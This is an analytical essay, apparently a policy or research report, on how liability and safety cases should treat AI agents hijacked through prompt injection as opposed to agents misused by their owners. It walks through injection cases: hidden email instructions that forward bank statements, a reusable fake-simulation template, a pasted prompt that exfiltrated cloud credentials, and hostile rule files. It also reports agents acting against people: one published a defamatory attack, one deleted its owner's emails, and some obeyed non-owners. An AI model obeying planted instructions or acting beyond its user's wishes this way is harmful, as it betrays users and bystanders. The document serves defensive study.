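The British government knows that the rules are unclear. In its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published in July, it acknowledged that the 2017 regulations came before AI agents and asked whether the provisions on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK payments* (2026). The Financial Conduct Authority had already announced in March that it would consider whether agent payments need new regulation (Payment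 Expert, 2026).

Authentication is awkward when an agent pays, because UK rules require the payer to prove her identity in two independent ways and to know the amount and the recipient. She can't provide a fingerprint for a payment made while she sleeps. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* suggests that a customer could complete the checks once, when she sets the agent up. That would be convenient, but it would give the bank a valid record of her approval for payments she had never seen.

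American regulators have done less. Chargeflow (2026), a company that sells payment-dispute software, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November. It reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, thinks this is the wrong time for new laws on agents but has warned companies against using agents to avoid blame.

### Card networks are writing their own rules

*The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, predicts that private rules will govern disputes over agent payments long before court rulings or legislation do. Card networks already set binding rules for the banks and merchants that use them, and they can change those rules without waiting for a new law.

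According to Mondaq's briefing, Visa now requires companies to register with it if they let users pay through agents. These companies must verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. American Express launched a system in April 2026 that includes protection for agent purchases. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* describes this as the first such protection from a card scheme.

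Google's Agent Payments Protocol tries to stop the hijack itself by requiring digitally signed records, called mandates, that tie a payment to the limits the user set. If a user signed a mandate to buy running shoes for under $100, a transfer of $2,000 to a stranger would not match it. The protection depends on how narrow the mandate is. A user who signs one to pay her household bills as they arrive may still lose money to a convincing false invoice.

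Mandates also produce evidence that both sides will want. Mondaq's *Who Said 'Buy'?* gives the example of a company whose agent's instructions were altered before a payment went out, and raises the question of who could show what the company had approved. In a hijack, a signed mandate could show that the user never asked for the payment. Without one, she may have to rely on the provider's logs.

Card network rules also have limits. US cardholders already have zero liability for unauthorised transactions under these rules, which is better than the law requires, but a user whose agent was hijacked would still have to show that the transaction was unauthorised. The Consumer Bankers Association also warns that agents looking for lower fees may pay by newer methods, such as digital currencies, that lack these protections. The user could then lose her right to a refund because her agent chose a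 payment method that was a few cents cheaper.

### Can a provider's terms leave the loss with the user?

Many online services hold customers responsible for whatever happens in their accounts. OpenAI's terms of use for US customers, effective December 2024, make the customer "responsible for all activities that occur under your account". They also cap OpenAI's liability to a customer at the greater of $100 and what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Someone who paid $20 a month and lost $2,000 to a hijack could recover at most $240 from OpenAI under that cap.

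Such a clause is reasonable when it stops a fraudster from blaming his agent for emails he told it to send. It is also reasonable when a customer shares her password with friends, because she can choose not to. It makes much less sense when an agent is hijacked, because a stranger is behind the activity in the customer's account and the provider is better placed than the customer to prevent it.

The law limits what these terms can do. In the United States, no agreement between a consumer and "any other person" can waive her rights under the law behind Regulation E, according to the CFPB's FAQs. That wording covers AI companies as well as banks. But a company could argue that its terms show she authorized the agent to pay, which would weaken her claim without formally waiving her rights. In the EU, the Product Liability Directive bars manufacturers from using a contract to exclude or limit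 their liability to an injured person under the directive. That rule applies only to damage the directive covers, so a clause excluding liability for stolen money could still be valid, although a separate EU law on unfair contract terms might invalidate it.

Mondaq's briefing describes disputes between users and the companies that provide their agents as the biggest unresolved legal risk. A company that follows Visa's rules may avoid Visa's fines, but its customers can still sue it for breach of contract or for letting the agent exceed its authority. Kamdar of Amazon Pay suggests dividing responsibility according to the customer's mandate. The customer might bear the loss if she failed to set proper limits, and the regulated firm behind the agent might bear it if the agent broke limits she had clearly set. Under this test, the firm would bear the loss from most hijacks, but the customer could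 bear it if the hijacker stayed within a vague mandate.

In Britain, the user may also find it harder to complain about the AI company than about her bank. GoCardless' *AI Adoption Plan* (2026) explains that general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are outside the rules for financial firms, so the usual routes to complaint and redress don't apply to them. GoCardless processes bank payments and wants agents to use them, so it has an interest in making this point.

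The public seems to lean toward holding providers responsible. In a YouGov survey of 2,184 British adults for GoCardless (2026), 44% thought the company providing an AI assistant should put right the assistant's payment mistakes, and 22% thought the payer should be accountable because she gave permission. The survey asked about mistakes such as paying the wrong business, but not about hijacks, where people might blame the payer even less.

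### When the user is the wrongdoer

In the fraud case, the user caused the harm, deserves the blame and should repay the strangers he cheated. At most, the provider made the fraud easier. It can still have a duty to refuse such requests and suspend abusers, and it deserves some blame if it keeps serving a customer after complaints that he is running a scam. But its role is more like that of a phone company whose customer makes fraudulent calls than that of the decorator.

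Product liability law fits this case poorly. The EU directive lets any injured person claim, so the strangers needn't have used the agent. But an agent that carries out its owner's orders isn't obviously defective, just as a kitchen knife isn't defective because someone uses it in a robbery. Manufacturers must allow for some foreseeable misuse, but the examples in the directive's recitals, such as a worker whose concentration lapses or a child who plays with a product, are very different from deliberate fraud. The strangers' losses would also be purely financial, and the directive doesn't cover such losses on their own.

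American payment law protects the strangers better than it protects the hijacked user. The CFPB's FAQs describe almost the same trick, in which a fraudster poses as a bank to get account details, but by phone instead of email, and they treat the resulting transfers as unauthorised. A stranger who gives her login to a convincing impostor therefore has clear guidance from the regulator on her side, while the hijacked user, who gave the attacker nothing, has to argue about who initiated the transfer.

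### Bug bounties already separate the two

Companies run bug bounties, programmes that pay outside researchers to report flaws in their products. The rules of these programmes show how firms distinguish hijacks from misuse in practice.

On 25 March, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty that accepts reports of text that can hijack "a victim's agent" and make it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. The programme covers agents such as Operator, Codex and the Atlas browser, and pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

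Jailbreaks are outside the programme. OpenAI handles the serious ones in private campaigns on particular kinds of harm, such as biological weapons. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited vetted researchers to find a single prompt that would make ChatGPT agent answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. The first to succeed would receive $25,000, and all participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement. The secrecy makes sense because such a prompt would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

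OpenAI sends reports of users exceeding their permissions to its older Security Bug Bounty, which deals with conventional software flaws, rather than to either of the other two programmes. Quarkslab's case of the patient who obtained someone else's records would belong in the Security Bug Bounty if it had happened in an OpenAI product.

The AI bounty that Google opened in October 2025 pays for attacks that change a victim's account or leak her data, but Google asks people to report jailbreaks through the product's feedback button. Microsoft's bounty for Copilot excludes prompt injections that affect only the attacker. Both firms therefore look at whether the attack reaches someone else's account or data, which is a fairly good test of whether the user is a victim.

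OpenAI's 50% threshold is harder to defend as a measure of danger. It spares staff from checking reports of attacks that worked once and never again, but an attacker can do harm with a lower success rate. Hidden text that hijacks one agent in five would fall short of the threshold, yet an attacker who got it in front of 1,000 agents would have about 200 victims.

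## Which arguments about misuse fail when the user is the victim?

Bug bounties treat hijacks and misuse separately, but a developer writing a safety case could easily confuse them. The developer may already have a good argument that its safeguards stop malicious users, but the same agent also has to resist hijackers. A step in that argument can be reused only if its assumptions about the attacker also hold for hijackers.

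Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out one of the most detailed arguments of this kind, for an imaginary developer of an AI assistant. They limit it to misuse, so a developer who used it to reassure victim users about hijacks would be applying it beyond its purpose. Work on hijacks can have the opposite gap. *SecPO* (2026), a method of training models to resist indirect prompt injection, doesn't cover users who make malicious requests.

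### How the misuse argument works

Without safeguards, the model in the example could give real help to someone who wants to cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that the safeguarded version adds less expected harm each year than a threshold the developer has chosen. The case does not specify the kind of harm, though parts of the evidence concern people trying to develop pathogens.

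The model focuses on novices, who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. In this model, safeguards work by wasting the novice's time. A novice who spends his evenings looking for jailbreaks makes slower progress and may give up.

To measure the wasted time, experts write a set of harmful requests representing what a novice would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get the safeguarded assistant to fulfil them. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading safeguards.

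This test simulates account bans. When a red-teamer does something that would have led to a ban, the developer tells him and adds the time he would have needed to get a new account. A separate team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

The developer then feeds the results into a model of uplift, which uses these quantities:

- **a** is the expected number of attempts a year.
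- **D** is the expected damage from each successful attempt.
- **T** is the time a novice is willing to spend on an attempt. It varies between people, and **f(t)** is its probability density, which describes how common each length of time t is.
- **p(t)** is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the novice spends time t on it. It has three versions: **p_none** with no AI assistant, **p_pre** with an assistant that has no safeguards, and **p_post** with the safeguarded assistant.
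- **Q** is the number of harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time when nothing blocks him.
- **E(r)** is the total time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests. It also varies between people.

The risk, meaning the expected damage per year, is:

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral runs over all times from zero upwards. It averages the chance of success over all novices, weighting each length of time by how many of them would spend that long. Putting p_none into the formula gives R(none), the risk with no assistant, and p_post gives R(post), the risk with the safeguarded one. Uplift is the difference:

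U = R(post) − R(none)

The red team's results enter through p_post. Without safeguards, r requests take a time of r/Q. With them, the same requests take r/Q + E(r), and the novice ends up with the chance of success that he would otherwise have had sooner:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In an example with invented numbers, novices make 100 attempts a year, and each success does $10 million of damage. Half of the novices give up after 30 days and the other half after 60. For every day of useful work, a novice has to spend another day evading the safeguards. After 30 days, he has therefore made only as much progress as he would have in 15 days without safeguards, when his chance of success would have been 1%.

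| | Spends 30 days | Spends 60 days | Average chance | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1% | $10 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 5% | 3.5% | $35 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 1% | 2% | 1.5% | $15 million |

The total risk with the safeguarded assistant is $15 million a year, but $10 million of that would exist anyway, so the uplift is $5 million. If the developer's threshold for uplift is $8 million, it can release the assistant. Without safeguards, the uplift would be $25 million, and the developer couldn't release it.

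At least one copy of the paper misprints the formula for R(none), using p_pre where the definitions call for p_none. With p_pre, the uplift could never be positive, because safeguards only slow a novice down and so p_post is never higher than p_pre. In the example, the uplift would be minus $20 million, which would mean that releasing the assistant had prevented harm.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They say some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can choose them to err on the side of caution. The developer also keeps testing after release. If it predicts from these tests that the risk will pass the threshold, it has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

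### Is there anything to subtract?

Subtracting R(none) means the developer isn't responsible for harm that would happen anyway, such as the damage done by novices who would have succeeded with just a library and a search engine.

The forwarded bank statement has no obvious counterpart without an agent. If no agent reads the user's mailbox, a hidden line telling an agent to forward her statement does nothing, so R(none) for this route is zero and the uplift is equal to the whole risk.

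Suppose hijackers rob 5,000 users a year and each loses $3,000. The total is $15 million, the same as in the misuse example, but all of it counts as uplift, so the developer exceeds its $8 million threshold. A developer that carried over the $10 million baseline from its misuse case would wrongly report $5 million of uplift and pass.

The developer can fairly reply that this defines the route too narrowly. Criminals stole bank details long before agents existed. A user who reads her own email can fall for a phishing message or send her statement to the wrong address. If the agent is better than she is at ignoring phishing, it might make her safer overall.

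The developer can set the baseline by how often users suffer the harm, whatever the method of attack. Suppose 0.5% of users who handle their own email lose money to phishing each year. Among users with an agent, only 0.2% lose money to phishing, but attackers who hijack the agent steal from another 0.4%. Their total risk is 0.6%, so the uplift is 0.1 percentage points. If the baseline counted only agent hijacking, it would be zero and the uplift would be 0.4 points.

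This reply is sound in principle, but the new baseline needs its own evidence. The developer would have to measure losses among comparable people who don't use agents, counting the same kinds of loss for both groups. It would also have to check who bears the losses. A careful user who never clicks on suspicious links had a phishing risk near zero before she used an agent. With the agent, she has a 0.4% risk of a hijack, which her care does nothing to reduce. The average risk has barely changed, but some of the losses have shifted to people who made no mistake. A limit on each user's risk could catch this shift, which a limit on the average would miss.

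The safety case needs to compare an agent under attack with a user who has no agent, but existing tests use an agent that isn't under attack as the baseline. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on 40 long computing tasks, such as debugging and deploying software, with and without planted instructions. This comparison isolates the effect of the attack, which engineers need to know in order to compare defences.

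### An ability that every email agent has

A developer can sometimes argue that its model isn't capable enough to help a malicious user cause harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this an inability safety case and treats it as a core reason a model might not need stronger safeguards.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out such a case for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They break the danger down into a threat actor, a way of causing harm and a target. In their main example, the developer tests whether the model lets a technical non-expert find or exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker up. If it doesn't, the model gives the non-expert no worrying uplift.

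Uplift of this kind is a gain in skill, but a stranger who hijacks an inbox agent gains access and needn't become more skilled. The agent needs no rare skill either, because forwarding an email is one of the first things a user would expect it to do. A weak model may be more dangerous here if it is worse at telling the user's wishes from a stranger's.

The argument still holds for an agent that has no tool for sending email. But whether an agent has that tool depends on the permissions its deployer gave it, which a test of the model's abilities wouldn't show.

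### Forty hours of work, 10,000 victims

In the misuse model, each novice has to get around the safeguards himself. He may find a ready-made jailbreak, so Clymer and colleagues let the red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets. Even with a perfect jailbreak, a novice still has weeks of other work to do. He can also use only a limited number of answers a day, which the example assumes to be three.

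A hijacker can develop one attack and reuse it on many users. Suppose he spends 40 hours writing an email that gets past an agent's safeguards, and it eventually works on 10,000 users. That is 14.4 seconds of work per victim. If better safeguards force him to spend 80 hours, it rises to 28.8 seconds. Doubling the time in the misuse example cut the risk from $35 million to $15 million, but here it would deter hardly any hijackers.

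There is some evidence that attackers can reuse their work this way. In the Arena competition, Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical successful attacks from one participant, who told the agent it was in a simulation and gave it a fake control panel. With small changes, this template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Attackers can reuse instructions planted on a public web page, as *AgentCanary* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, points out. Online criminals reused attacks before agents existed. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many users they reach, from targeted ones, which take effort for each user.

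Reuse also changes how the developer should read its red team's results. The typical red-teamer's time is informative if every novice has to find his own way past the safeguards, but the fastest red-teamer's time matters most if one hijacker can use the same attack on 10,000 inboxes. If one tester succeeds in a weekend, it is little reassurance that nine others found nothing in a month. The hijacker may also be a professional, whereas the misuse argument only requires a red team more competent than the average novice.

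### Attackers have bills too

The effort argument deserves more consideration than the 14.4-second figure suggests, because writing the email is only part of the attacker's job. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that most internet users come to no harm in a typical year, even though so many have weak defences, because a mass attack has to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but learning a million dogs' names costs more than the accounts would bring in. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* similarly argues that many attacks are technically possible but would lose money.

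For a mass hijack, the attacker's profit is roughly:

ns(v − k) − nc − F

Here n is the number of hostile emails that agents read, s is the chance that each one works, v is what the attacker can earn from each victim, k is the cost of turning that victim's data into money, c is the cost of delivering each email, and F is the fixed cost of writing the attack.

Suppose the attacker values his 40 hours at $2,000 and reaches ten million inboxes for $1,000. One email in 1,000 works, which gives him 10,000 bank statements. Each is worth $20 to him but takes $18 of work to exploit, so he nets $20,000 from the statements. After subtracting the initial $3,000, he keeps $17,000.

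| What the defenders change | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $17,000 |
| Writing the attack takes twice as long | $15,000 |
| Only one email in 10,000 works | −$1,000 |
| Exploiting each statement costs $2 more | −$3,000 |

So safeguards can deter a hijacker, mainly by making most of his attempts fail or by making him spend more time or money on each victim. Making him work longer on the attack itself, which the misuse test measures, matters less. A bank that asks one more question before it accepts a stolen statement as proof of identity may do more good than safeguards that take him another 40 hours to evade.

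Attackers also face some uncertainty. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), which tests attacks that tamper with an agent's task, observes that an attacker can't control whether or when an agent reads what he planted. Its attacks also depend on the tools and records of one simulated workplace, so an attacker would have to redesign them for a real one. A real attacker would also have to do extra work to find out what the Arena's participants were shown in advance.

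It is hard to judge how much these costs protect users. The reusable template in the Arena suggests that adapting an attack can take only a few words. An attacker with his own agent might also look up dogs' names far more cheaply than anyone could in 2011. And a jealous ex-partner or a spy doesn't need an attack to be profitable.

The misuse model fits targeted attacks better. An attacker who targets one company's finance director has to study her, tailor the attack to her agent and perhaps try several times, all for a single victim. Safeguards that waste his time might therefore make him give up. But he chose her because she is worth a lot of effort, so the developer would have to estimate his patience separately from that of a novice or a mass attacker.

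### Bans and identity checks

A malicious user whose account is banned has to spend time replacing it, and in the misuse case the developer counts that time as part of the protection. Suppose a red-teamer needs ten hours to find a working jailbreak and loses three accounts along the way, each of which would take another ten hours to replace. The developer records 40 hours. A hijacker who emails the same jailbreak to strangers puts no account of their own at risk, so the developer has to subtract the 30 hours for replacing accounts.

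Identity checks also fall short after an agent is hijacked, because they identify the account holder, who is the victim. The records may make her look guilty, since the agent acted from her account. Reporting the account to the police doesn't help unless someone traces the attack back to the email used to hijack the agent.

These measures still have some value, because an attacker has to develop his attack somewhere. The obvious method is to open an account, connect a spare mailbox and send it hostile emails until one works. He could instead practise on an open-weight model running on his own computer, but the results may not carry over. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of the Arena's successful attacks, none of those that had worked on the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On more vulnerable models, they worked 25% to 64%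 of the time.

A developer with a robust model could therefore slow hijackers down by spotting the accounts they practise on. The developer would need to be careful, since security researchers practise attacks too, and a practice account looks much like an unusually unlucky victim's. The delay would also occur only once per attack, like the rest of the time spent writing it.

### The agent has nothing to refuse

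The argument about misuse depends on experts being able to list harmful requests. They can do this for pathogens because a request for help with one is dangerous whoever makes it. Such a list is much harder to write for an inbox agent, because the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it. For example, "Send my March statement to this address" is an ordinary errand if the user asked for it, but theft if a stranger did.

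A classifier that screens what users type will miss a hijack that arrives by email. Screening the email instead helps only if its text shows that it is malicious. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that whether an agent should send a reply depends on what its user delegated to it. They found that classifiers shown only the incoming email did little better than chance at spotting false claims of permission.

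An attacker can also split his instructions across several documents. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes attacks of this kind, in which each part can look harmless and the agent combines them while doing its job. Malicious users can do something similar by asking several innocent-looking questions, but they combine the answers themselves. Splitting therefore weakens classifiers against both hijackers and malicious users.

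Nguyen and colleagues tested how well safeguards built for chatbots work on agents. In cases chosen because attacks often succeeded, hijacks worked 58.2% of the time with no defence and about 44% of the time with classifiers designed to catch unsafe chat. Stricter instructions in the agent's prompt cut the rate to 14.3%, but made some agents worse at their tasks. The absolute rates reflect hard cases and a mix of old and new models, but the ranking suggests that developers who reuse their chat classifiers will get less protection from them than from stricter instructions.

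In the same study, most attacks failed without an explicit refusal, perhaps because the agent ignored the planted text or never came across it. When no defences were used, the average attack success rate was 19.6%, and none of the 19 models explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs.

When someone tries to hijack an agent, the user usually still wants her task done. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) points out that an agent can lower the attack success rate by refusing everything, but then it also abandons the user's legitimate task. The misuse test therefore has to be scored differently when the user is the victim. A completely unhelpful answer gets a perfect score against a malicious user. In a hijack, an agent that reads a hostile email and refuses to summarise the inbox blocks the attack but fails its user, and anyone who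 can email her can make it fail again.

Refusal still works when the planted instruction would be harmful no matter who gave it. If a hidden line tells the victim's agent to pose as a bank and email everyone in her address book, the agent can recognise the fraud just as it would if she had asked for it herself. This protects bystanders more than it protects the user, because a hijacker targeting her often gives the agent an instruction she could reasonably have given.

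### A month is too long

Clymer and colleagues give their developer a month to respond to growing risk. They call the figure arbitrary, but they test it in a simulation where someone releases a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards at once. The risk takes three months to pass the threshold because the novices who benefit still need weeks or months to finish their attempts, so a month is quick enough in that case. They add that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats as an open question.

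Hijacks are fast threats. The agent forwards the statement within seconds of reading the email, so there is no half-finished attempt for the developer to interrupt. Each day of delay produces more victims:

victims = h × (d + m)

Here h is the number of hijacks per day, d is the number of days until the developer discovers the attack, and m is the number of days it then takes to fix the agent.

The misuse case already includes daily updates that patch known jailbreaks, so suppose the repair time m is one day. If an attack hijacks 500 agents a day, goes undetected for 29 days and takes one more day to repair, it produces 15,000 victims. Cutting the repair to an hour would spare fewer than 500 of them, while discovering the attack after one day instead of 29 would spare 14,000. Discovery is harder than repair because many victims don't notice anything wrong and so don't report it.

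The simulation also assumes that a leaked jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts or when. This simplification is tolerable for projects that take months, but it would badly understate the danger of hijacks, because a criminal with a working attack has a strong incentive to use it on as many inboxes as possible before the developer finds out.

A developer can reply that it doesn't need a complete repair to stop the losses. It could switch off sending to new addresses within minutes and take its time over the rest. Restricting access is the extreme option in the misuse case, but it may have to come first for hijacks. The developer would need to decide in advance how much it is willing to inconvenience honest users because of an unconfirmed alarm.

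### What the developer can keep

Clymer and colleagues' testing methods apply better to hijacks than their conclusions do. They pay red-teamers for getting past the safeguards and give them no shares in the company, so the red-teamers gain nothing from a reassuring result. They also keep the harmful requests secret from the people who build the safeguards. All of this would make sense for hijacks if the red-teamer got the victim's email address instead of an account.

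Developers have to keep testing for both threats after release. *SecPO* warns that stronger attacks may defeat its own defence, as new attacks have defeated other defences that once seemed secure. Goemans and colleagues want developers to watch for new kinds of attack and to revise the safety case when they find one. Developers can patch against both threats too, but a patch for a hijack has to leave the agent able to read the email that carried the attack.

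The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of the paper's authors work, presents the case as one of several approaches. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI expects that some developers will need to adapt the framework to different threats. Adapting it to hijacks would require extensive changes.

| Argument about misuse | What fails in a hijack | What survives | What needs changing |
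|---|---|---|---|
| Much of the harm would happen without the AI | Without an agent, this route to harm doesn't exist | A comparison with phishing and with users' own mistakes | Measure the baseline among similar people without agents, and check who loses |
| The model isn't capable enough to help | Forwarding an email takes no special skill | An agent without a sending tool can't send | Argue from permissions instead of ability |
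| Evading the safeguards takes too long | One attack can serve thousands of victims | Costs per victim, and effort in targeted attacks | Estimate the attacker's profit, and look at the fastest red-teamer |
| Bans and identity checks deter offenders | They reach the victim's account | They may expose accounts used for practice | Leave time lost to bans out of the evasion estimate |
| The model refuses and classifiers block | The user's request is innocent, and the action may be too | Refusing acts that are harmful whoever asks | Judge actions against what the user wanted, and count abandoned tasks as failures |
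| The developer can respond within a month | A hijack takes seconds | Daily patching and the power to restrict access | Speed up discovery, and restrict risky actions before the full repair |
| Red-teaming gives a cautious estimate of risk | Testers who attack from their own accounts miss the threat | Independent, well-paid testers and continuous testing | Let testers attack through email, web pages and documents |

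## What if the user is careless, or only claims to be a victim?

A developer can use different safeguards for victims and offenders only if it can tell them apart. That is easy in the examples of the forwarded bank statement and the fraudulent emails, because we already know who wanted the harm. A real investigation starts with a harmful action and a user who denies asking for it. She may be an innocent victim or a careless one, or she may have ordered the action and planted evidence to hide it.

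### Five cases that fit badly

| Case | Who intended the harm | Who could have prevented it | Who was harmed | Is the user a victim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user turns off confirmations, and a stranger hijacks her agent | The stranger | The user and the provider | The user | Yes |
| A user pastes or installs hostile text unawares | Whoever wrote the text | Mostly the provider or her employer | The user or her employer | Yes |
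| One member of a shared agent attacks another | The attacking member | Whoever runs the agent | The other member | The other member is; the attacker isn't |
| A hijacked agent defrauds everyone in the user's address book | The third-party attacker | Mostly the provider | The strangers, and the user's reputation | Yes, and so are the strangers |
| A user plants an injection to hide his own order | The user | The provider, if it recognises the fraud | The strangers he targets | No |

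Turning off confirmations makes a theft easier, but a user who does so still doesn't want a stranger to have her bank statement. Turning them off isn't always careless, either. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users of its coding agent approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic has also built a mode that approves safer actions automatically, because of approval fatigue. A provider that offers such a setting can hardly call everyone who uses it reckless. Giving an agent access it doesn't need is harder to excuse. A user who connects her mailbox to an agent that only looks up train times has taken a risk for nothing, although the provider could have declined the access.

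People can also give a harmful order without understanding it. In February 2026, a researcher testing Anthropic's defences emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked for help running it. The prompt read like routine setup instructions, but it included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic calls this direct prompt injection because the instruction came through the user, although here the user was the target.

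A user can install hostile text with even less involvement. Coding projects often contain rule files, which an agent adds to every request it sends to the model. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that seven of the eight coding agents they examined load these files without notifying the user. So a programmer who downloads a stranger's project may install the stranger's instructions without knowing they exist.

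When people share an agent, both the attacker and the victim can be users. In Quarkslab's medical assistant, the patient who supplied the hidden instructions and the patient whose records he obtained were both users. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, cite laboratory tests in which agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, obeyed people other than their owners. If the attacker and the victim share one account, a ban would punish both. OpenClaw's transcripts can help distinguish them, because messages sent through Telegram include the sender's name and ID.

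A user who plants the injection himself is the hardest to catch. Suppose the fraudster from the earlier example emails himself a hidden instruction telling his agent to pose as a bank and write to a list of strangers. He then asks the agent to summarize his inbox. If the agent obeys the email, he can show investigators a harmless request and a hostile message, the same evidence a real victim would have.

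People accused of computer crimes made similar claims long before agents existed. In 2003, an English jury acquitted Aaron Caffrey, a teenager accused of attacking the Port of Houston's computers. He said that someone else had controlled his machine through a Trojan horse. The prosecution's expert found no trace of one, and Caffrey replied that it could have deleted itself. A fraudster with an agent can support his story with better evidence, because he can leave the hostile email in his inbox for investigators to find.

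### The operator who denied giving the order

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the popular Python library Matplotlib, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun. A long personal attack on him then appeared on the agent's blog. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the project as a "social experiment".

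The operator denied ordering the post or reading it before publication, but admitted to supervising the agent very little. When it reported comments on its code, they usually told it something like "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh's account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), gives evidence for and against the denial. Supporting it, the agent had been active for 59 hours without a break, wrote faster than a person could, and didn't make the operator's spelling mistakes in its posts. But the operator could have messaged the agent at any time and could have invented the whole explanation.

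Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person posed as an agent. These are only his estimates, and he was the target of the attack. He had no record of the agent's activity beyond what it did on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. The operator had switched between several companies' models, so no company could see everything the agent was doing.

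If the denial is true, the operator was neither a malicious user nor a victim user, because nobody hijacked the agent. An investigator therefore has to consider at least three explanations: the user ordered the action, an outsider caused it, or the agent did it unprompted. An agent can also harm its own user unprompted. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) cites a news report about a safety director at Meta who lost control of her agent, which deleted her emails.

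### What can show who gave the order?

The first thing to check is what the user asked for. If the fraudster typed "pose as their bank", there is little to dispute. If the user asked only for a summary, the transcript supports her account. But the pasted prompt at Anthropic would look like an order from the employee. A message labelled as the user's may not even come from a person. Gruber and Hilgert found that when OpenClaw's main agent delegates a task to a helper agent, the helper's transcript can contain instructions that appear to come from a user.

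A user may not have ordered an action even if it fits her plans. *ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested attackers who could read a user's earlier conversation with her agent. Such an attacker might mention a transfer that really had failed and present a new payment as the way to complete it. On the AgentDojo benchmark, these attacks succeeded 33.8% of the time against one model, compared with 20.3% for the benchmark's own attack. Most strangers can't read a user's conversations, but a former partner or a colleague might be able to. *AttriGuard* (2026) also warns that attackers can easily manipulate a test based on whether an action looks plausible.

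A better test traces each instruction to its source. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that works backwards from a suspicious action. It compares the agent's tool calls with the user's request and traces the ones that depart from it. If they trace back to outside content, such as a web page, the program classifies the action as a hijack. Otherwise it doesn't, since the agent may have made a mistake.

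The tracing method detected about 97% of 600 successful injections and in about 94% identified where the hostile text had entered. On harmless tasks, it wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate steps as departures from the request. In one example, a web page gets an agent to add an attacker's key to the user's code-hosting account and then clear its own memory. The user would learn from the trace that the key needs to be revoked.

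These results depend on good records. The program uses the agent's written reasoning to connect its actions, and when the researchers linked the actions only by time order, detection fell from 98% to 78%. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) points out that the links can be hard to follow because an agent may read a passage early and restate it in its own words much later. The program also finds where an instruction entered but not who wrote it. If a fraudster emailed himself the instruction from a second address, the program would probably mistake it for a hijack.

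A language model asked to read the records may also guess when they don't contain the answer. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, gave Anthropic's Sonnet model records in which an agent cited its sources by label. In 28 cases, the researchers left out the table matching labels to documents, which Sonnet needed to give a definite answer. It should have replied that it couldn't tell, but in 26 cases it made unsupported claims about the source, and 22 of those answers happened to be right. An investigator who checked only the answers would have thought Sonnet fairly reliable, but a guess isn't enough reason to close someone's account.

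Tool logs can show that the agent sent the statement, when, and to which address, but they may not show why. Anthropic notes that after a hijack, the log contains only a successful, authorised call. Yao and colleagues could learn more because their logs also recorded what the agent had read and how it had reasoned.

Logs are also weaker evidence when the suspect controls them. OpenClaw keeps its records on the user's computer and deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours, but it renames deleted transcripts instead of erasing them. Gruber and Hilgert suggest looking for tool calls that appear in the logs but not in the transcript, which could be a sign of tampering. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which nobody, including the agent's operator, could deny or alter a recorded action without detection. That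 would stop a fraudster from deleting his order, but it wouldn't reveal who wrote the email in his inbox.

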